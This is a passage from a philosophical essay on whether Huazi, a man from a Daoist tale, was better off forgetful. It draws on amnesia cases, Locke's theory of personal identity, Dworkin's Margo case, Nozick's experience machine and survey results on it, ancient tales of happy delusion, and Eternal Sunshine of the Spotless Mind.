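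Henry Molaison is the usual counterexample. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon operated on his brain to stop his epilepsy and left him unable to form new memories. Suzanne Corkin, a neuroscientist who studied him for 46 years, describes him in *Who Was H.M.?*, an extract from her book in Popular Science, as a pleasant, docile man with a keen sense of humour, who knew his memory was poor and accepted it. However, BrainFacts' *Patient Zero* notes that the surgeon had removed the amygdala on both sides as well as the hippocampus. The amygdala is closely involved in fear, so its removal may explain Molaison's calm as much as his forgetting does. Patients with hippocampal damage seem, if anything, more anxious and depressed than his case would suggest. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a study in which both the patients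 and their close relatives said the patients had become more emotional and more socially anxious since falling ill.

Wearing became calmer. Seven years after the infection he moved from a psychiatric ward to a small country home with attentive staff, and by the time Sacks met him in 2005 he was talkative and often cheerful, though his amnesia was as bad as ever. He still had outbursts about being dead, but Deborah would distract him, and Sacks writes that no mood seemed to linger. That is hard to reconcile with the film experiments, unless distraction works by replacing the old mood with a new one. So Huazi may well have been as untroubled as he says, but forgetting alone would not have made him so, and whoever looked after him may deserve some of the credit.

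### One person or several

The claim that Huazi was better off without his memory assumes that he was the same person with and without it. John Locke's theory of personal identity, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, puts this in doubt. Locke held that someone is the same person only as far back as he is conscious of his past actions and thoughts. He is the same man as long as his living body continues. Locke concluded that someone who permanently loses the memory of part of his life is the same man as before but not the same person. He thought the law reflected this distinction, since it did not punish a sane man for what he had done while mad.

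If Huazi when ill was a different person from Huazi when well, the Confucian may have destroyed one to bring back the other. On a strict reading of Locke, the sick Huazi was a new person every day, because he did not remember the day before. The cure then harmed only the last of these people, who would have ceased to exist that night anyway. Hardly anyone will believe this, and the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised a famous objection to the theory behind it. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Later followers of Locke answered that overlapping chains of memory are enough to make one person.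 This answers Reid's objection, but it does not make the sick Huazi one person over time, because he had no memories linking one day to the next.

Locke's example concerns memories that can't be retrieved, but the Confucian did retrieve Huazi's. If having retrievable memories is enough, Huazi was the same person throughout his illness and cure. Things other than recollection may also make someone the same person over time. *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia* points out that people with Alzheimer's disease still recognise familiar faces and use cutlery, and can even learn to waltz without remembering the lessons. Huazi is perhaps a weaker example of bodily memory, since he forgets to walk, but he still knows what clothes and food are for.

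Huazi has no doubt that he and the man who forgot are the same person. He calls that man "I" and wants to be him again. If he is right, he can complain about what the cure did to him, but he cannot also say that the decades he now remembers belong to somebody else.

### Margo and the earlier Huazi

Philosophers have argued over a similar conflict between a person's earlier and later interests since Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo was a middle-aged woman with Alzheimer's disease who was sociable and plainly enjoyed her days. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia. He thinks they should follow it, even though she is happy.

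Dworkin argues from a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in things people do because they like the experience. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, explains that for Dworkin, people who don't enjoy a casual game of golf are not making a mistake, and their lives are no worse for missing it. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well as a whole, and a person whose critical interests are not met is worse off even if he feels fine. Dworkin thinks that critical interests usually matter more, and that Margo's are the ones she formed before she fell ill.

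On this view, the family were probably right to have Huazi treated. He had a wife, sons and property, and nothing in the story suggests that he had ever hoped to be free of them. His contentment while ill, if he was content, would count for less than the life he had been building. Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin. She argues that the interests of patients who can no longer decide for themselves depend on their current mental and physical capacities, and that values they no longer care about should not override their present welfare. While ill, Huazi wanted clothes, food and light, and he presumably had all three until the Confucian took them away to test him.

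Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, many of them can still value things, and not merely want them, well after they have lost their grasp of their life as a whole. If the sick Huazi had valued his openness in this way, his family would have had a strong reason to leave him alone. But the tests show only that he wanted things, and he did not praise the openness until he was cured. The dispute continues, with Shelton and Geppert (2025) answering a complaint that their paper on feeding patients with dementia had missed the central issue between Dworkin and Dresser.

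Hershenov (2016) objects that Dworkin's two kinds of interest do not explain why a patient with dementia has an interest in a cure. He argues that the earlier critical interests do not survive the destruction of the brain that produced them, and that the later experiential ones may not include a wish to recover. Yet a cure for Margo would surely be good for her. Most people would have said the same about Huazi, but his speech is an unusual example of a patient complaining about being cured.

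Unlike Margo, Huazi also becomes competent again, which reverses how Dworkin's argument applies to him. Dworkin, quoted in Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, says that someone in Margo's condition has no sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future". Huazi gets back almost exactly this sense, and objects to it. Suppose he signed a document that evening asking his family never to cure him again. Dworkin would have to take it seriously as a competent man's decision about the shape of his life. He could fairly ask Huazi to wait until he had calmed down, because a wish to escape a bad morning is an experiential interest, however strongly Huazi feels it. If Huazi still wanted to sign a year later, it would be much harder to refuse him.

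### Consent and the family's claims

Huazi did not agree to the tests or to the secret treatment. He probably could not have given lasting consent, since he would have forgotten it by the next day. But he could look for a light when he was in the dark, so he could perhaps have told his family whether he minded being ill. They could have asked him on several days and compared his answers.

The family had claims of their own, though. Huazi could not remember a gift from morning to evening, so someone else must have managed the household's obligations. The sons owed their father care, and by the standards of the time they would have disgraced themselves by leaving him untreated. The fee they offered would also have come partly out of their own inheritance. These claims don't show that the cure was good for Huazi, because a family can have every right to want a man back even if he is happier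 away. But they do matter in judging how he treats his family afterwards. Even if his argument is sound, it shows only that they harmed him by mistake, and he throws out his wife for it. If his forgetful years were as untroubled as he says, she probably helped to keep them that way.

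## How the story compares with the experience machine

Huazi judges his two conditions only by how they felt to him. Philosophers call the general form of this view mental statism, the claim that only what a life is like from the inside makes it go well or badly for the person living it. The standard argument against it is the experience machine, a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick in which people can swap their real lives for more agreeable ones in a tank. Huazi fits the view Nozick was arguing against less closely than he first seems to.

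### Nozick's machine

Nozick, in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they want. Someone who uses it floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain. While plugged in, he does not know about the tank and thinks he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs him to stay outside.

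Nozick expects his readers to refuse, and he gives three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. He calls such a person an "indeterminate blob", which makes plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines people to a world that other people made, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick concludes that something matters to us besides our experiences.

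The conclusion doesn't follow from the refusals alone, since most people can want something that isn't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. If something else explained the refusals better, the argument would be much weaker.

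### How much of the argument reaches Huazi

Nozick was not writing about Huazi, so applying his argument to the story involves some extrapolation. Nozick's readers decide before they enter the machine, while Huazi speaks after he has been cured. The 1974 machine includes a moment like Huazi's, a short break every two years when the user knows about both lives and decides whether to go back. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 9% of the people who refused the machine said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Huazi's first morning with his memory is roughly what they feared. When Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he asked about plugging in for the rest of one's life, with no breaks.

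Huazi's illness also did not put him in a false world. The street he stood in and the presents he forgot were real. Nozick's objection to man-made worlds therefore largely doesn't apply to him, and a Daoist could even use it in his favor. Nozick notes that some people see psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others see them as a way to a deeper reality. An admirer of Huazi's "boundless" state could likewise say that he had lost only the human distinctions that hide the Way. The contrast with the sages counts against this reading, but Nozick's argument does not rule it out.

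The machine supplies any pleasure its users like, whereas Huazi claims only relief. His case therefore gives little support to hedonism, the version of mental statism that counts only pleasure and pain. If he noticed neither joys nor sorrows for decades, a hedonist would have to score those years at about zero. An ordinary life with slightly more joy than sorrow would score higher, so even without Nozick's argument, a hedonist might well tell Huazi to keep his memory and wait for the shock to pass.

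Nozick's first two reasons apply only in part. Huazi really gave presents, but he could not do anything that took longer than he could remember, such as keeping a promise or settling a quarrel. He was also a particular sort of person, with wants and presumably a temperament, and not what Nozick calls an "indeterminate blob". But loyalty and gratitude need some memory of the other person, and it is hard to see how he could have had much of either.

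A deeper difficulty is that the machine would leave most people without things they want, while Huazi would like to stop wanting such things. In 1989 Nozick described a man who is proud of his art and his family, although his critics only pretend to admire him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Nozick says such a man wants his beliefs to be true, not just the pleasure of holding them. Huazi, after his cure, wants neither success nor failure and neither love nor hate.

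Nozick's answer is that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. But imagining the machine can reveal only what people desire, so this claim needs other support, and Nozick asserts it more than he argues for it. He also sets aside whether the machine would be better than something extremely bad, such as a life of torture. If Huazi's turmoil is as bad as he thinks, he could prefer forgetting without contradicting Nozick.

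### The man of Argos and Thrasyllus

Two stories from Greece and Rome come much closer to the experience machine than Huazi's does. The Roman poet Horace, in *The Epistles* (here in A. S. Kline's 2005 translation), tells of a man in Argos who sat alone in an empty theatre and applauded, believing he was watching fine tragic actors. He was otherwise a good neighbour, a charming host and kind to his wife. He forgave his slaves' faults and had the sense to keep away from cliffs and open wells. His relatives cured him with hellebore, a poisonous plant that ancient doctors gave for madness. "Ah, you've killed me, friends, not saved me," he told them, because they had taken away his pleasure and his favourite illusion by force.

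Horace, explaining to a friend why he has not sent any poems, says he would rather be a bad writer who enjoys his faults than see sense and snarl. But after telling the story he adds that it is of course wise to see sense and leave toys to the young, so he does not simply take the man's side. Sententiae Antiquae's *A Happy Side of Madness* (2019) translates nearly the same story, set in Abydos, from a collection of marvels attributed to Aristotle. That man's madness lifts without any mention of relatives or medicine, so he has nobody to accuse, and he says only that it was the most enjoyable time of his life.

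Thrasyllus, an Athenian, believed that every ship arriving at Piraeus, the port of Athens, was his. Athenaeus tells the story in *The Deipnosophists*, taking it from a lost book on pleasure by the philosopher Heraclides of Pontus. Thrasyllus recorded the ships in his account books, sent them out again, and welcomed them home with the joy of a very rich man. Then his brother Crito came back from Sicily and handed him over to a doctor, who cured him. Thrasyllus used to say afterwards that he had never been happier than during his delusion. In the translation in Coughlin's *Heraclides of Pontus on the joy of madness* (2018), Thrasyllus explains that he had felt no pain and an overwhelming amount of pleasure.

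Thrasyllus did not ask about ships that were lost, so he had a shipowner's gains without the losses. Huazi's illness relieved him of both, which may be why only Thrasyllus talks about pleasure. Thrasyllus also seems to have coped quite well with being cured. In the version by the later writer Aelian, he often recalled his years at the port and his pleasure in ships that were not his. Such memories are themselves enjoyable, and Huazi does not appear to have any.

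In Horace's story and Thrasyllus's, as in Huazi's, the family steps in uninvited, the treatment works, and the patient regrets it. But the man of Argos and Thrasyllus are much more like people who have left an experience machine, since each had a false world and delighted in it. The man of Argos is the harder case for Nozick, because he seems to have lost only some time at the theatre to his delusion. Nozick allowed in 1989 that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses, so he could perhaps have let the man keep his imagined plays. He would have found it harder to approve of Thrasyllus, who, according to Aelian, moved to the port and spent many years there.

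### Who refuses the machine, and why

Nozick was right that most people would refuse the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of the people in Weijers's survey refused the 1974 machine, and 71% refused a shorter version in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018). The dispute is about their reasons. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. People who refuse the machine because they value reality should also choose to leave it.

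In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard gave students a reversed version of the experience machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been in an experience machine all along. You can go back to your real life or stay connected. The McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes the condition for staying: "we'll remove the memories of this conversation taking place". Anyone who stays therefore also chooses to forget, which makes De Brigard's question closer to Huazi's than Nozick's is.

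The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality. De Brigard gave each version of his scenario to 24 students, so 13% is three people. The figure also seems to come from a version in which the person's real life is in a maximum-security prison, and few people would leave a pleasant illusion for that. The versions with a better life outside divided the students much more evenly, but that is still far from the large majority who refuse to plug in. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current state because it is the current one. On this account, people are reluctant to give up the life they have been living, whether or not it is real.

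In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to write a fairer scenario. He asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her time in a machine and had enjoyed herself most there. 55% chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's version. Removing distractions from the wording accounted for 16 of those points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. Weijers counts only the last step as neutralising status quo bias, so by his figures the bias explains less than a third of the change, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken it.

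Some people refused for reasons that had little to do with reality or the status quo. About a third of those who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey seemed to ignore its terms, for example by worrying that it would break down. Löhr found in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the thought experiment, and were only slightly more consistent than other people.

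When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes the question, because the pill alters how people feel but not what they perceive. They lose feelings that suit their circumstances but stay in the real world. That is a fair criticism for Nozick's purposes, but it makes the pill a better comparison for Huazi, who also stayed in the real world and stopped responding to it in the usual way. However, the pill adds pleasure and leaves memory alone, so the 53% figure doesn't show that people would choose his forgetting.

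Basil Smith has raised a different objection to the bias explanation. *Experience machine experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports his suggestion that people who choose to keep their current lives may be rationally protecting relationships they already have. That may well explain some of the survey answers, but it does not explain Huazi, who has just thrown out his wife and wants his old condition back.

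Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by asking people to compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one in a machine. In a 2017 survey by Richard Rowland, over 90% said that a stranger should choose the real one, but the survey had no option for calling the two equally good. A version for Huazi would compare two equally calm lives, one with memory and one without. Most people would probably prefer the life with memory. If so, they think memory is worth something apart from how it feels, but their choice doesn't show how much calm they would give up for it.

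### What status quo bias predicts for Huazi

What status quo bias predicts depends on which condition counts as Huazi's status quo. If it is his condition when he makes his speech, after his memory has returned, the bias should make him want to keep his memory, but he wants to lose it. His preference would then deserve extra weight, because he holds it despite the bias.

But De Brigard was talking about the life people have experienced so far, and Huazi had been forgetting for decades. On this reading, the bias predicts what he says. He may want to forget because he is used to it, in which case his preference would be weak evidence that forgetting was better.

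The second reading seems more natural, but it is odd to describe Huazi as attached to a life he could not remember from one day to the next. He may still have been used to it, since people with severe amnesia can learn what they like and dislike. In one sense, the Confucian also returned him to an older status quo, his life before the illness.

A later conversation with Huazi would help decide between these readings. If he wants to forget only because forgetting is familiar, the wish should fade as he gets used to remembering, and after a year he might be just as unwilling to lose his memory again. If he still wanted to lose it, status quo bias would no longer explain much. The bias is less likely to explain his family's preference, because they had lived with his forgetting for years and still offered half their property for a cure.

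De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible reasons for refusing the machine. This fits what Huazi says about the future rather well. He dreads gains as well as losses, as someone might who disliked uncertainty enough to give up good outcomes to avoid bad ones. But risk aversion doesn't explain why he complains about the past in the same words, since the past carries no risk.

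### Erased memories

In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), Clementine pays a company to erase her former boyfriend Joel from her memory, and when he finds out, he has her erased from his. Grau, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory* (2006), calls the procedure "a kind of reverse experience machine" because it takes experiences away instead of supplying them. (Kolber's reversed machine is different.) Grau argues that in both cases people give up truth for pleasure or relief, and that many of us value truth for its own sake.

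Grau goes further and says that losing the truth can harm someone who feels no loss. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. Most people would call the man unfortunate even if he never finds out. Grau also uses Steven Luper's distinction between harms that wound and harms that deprive. Joel feels no wound once the procedure is over, but it has deprived him of part of his past. Grau thinks the procedure can also harm the person Joel has erased from his memory, because we have a duty not to falsify our record of people we were close to.

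On this view, Huazi's illness harmed him for decades without his feeling it. He did nothing wrong by falling ill, but his wish to have the illness back is more like Joel's decision to erase his memories. Grau compares such erasure to self-mutilation, drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that people must not treat themselves merely as a means to a more tolerable life.

The film's counterpart to the Confucian is Mary, who works for the company. When she discovers that she has had the procedure herself, she steals the patients' files and sends them back to the patients. Like the Confucian, she returns a painful past to people who have not asked for it. Grau thinks that she may be justified despite the suffering she will cause, though he admits that it might be too great. He notes that the film does not show the full results. A patient might have turned on her, as Huazi did when he chased the Confucian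 with a spear.

Part of Grau's case also counts against the cure. Kant objected to rehabilitating criminals by manipulating their personalities, and Grau suggests that patients who object after an erasure have suffered a similar violation, even if they agreed beforehand. The Confucian's cure fits this description, since Huazi objected as soon as it was over. Grau could answer that restoring a mind is different from mutilating it. That is plausible, but he would be assuming that having the memories is better than not having them, which Huazi disputes.

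The best reply to Grau starts from what he concedes. He admits that he cannot justify the value of truth to someone who does not already share it, but says that nobody can justify the value of pleasure either. He also says that people want not only a happy life but a meaningful one, in which they realise their deepest values, and for his essay's purposes those can be whatever values they hold. Nagel's betrayed man lacks the loyalty he cares about, whereas Huazi, to judge by his speech, does not care about having his past. If people are deprived only when they lack something they value, forgetting deprived Huazi of very little, and the cure deprived him of a good deal.

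This reply works only if a speech made on the morning of the cure expresses what Huazi really values. He presumably valued his past before he fell ill, as Margo valued hers. Grau allows that severe trauma can outweigh the duty to remember, and that it would be cruel to deny relief to someone suffering from it. Huazi's gains and losses sound like those of any long life rather than trauma, although remembering them all at once might be traumatic. If his turmoil lasted, Grau's exception would probably cover him.

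The reply also does not account for the people Huazi would forget. Driver (2009), in *Memory, Desire, and Value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, thinks it would be much too radical to say that people ought not to have memories erased, but she says that any harm to the person forgotten has to be weighed. For Huazi that would mean his wife and sons, whom he does not mention when he asks for his forgetting back.
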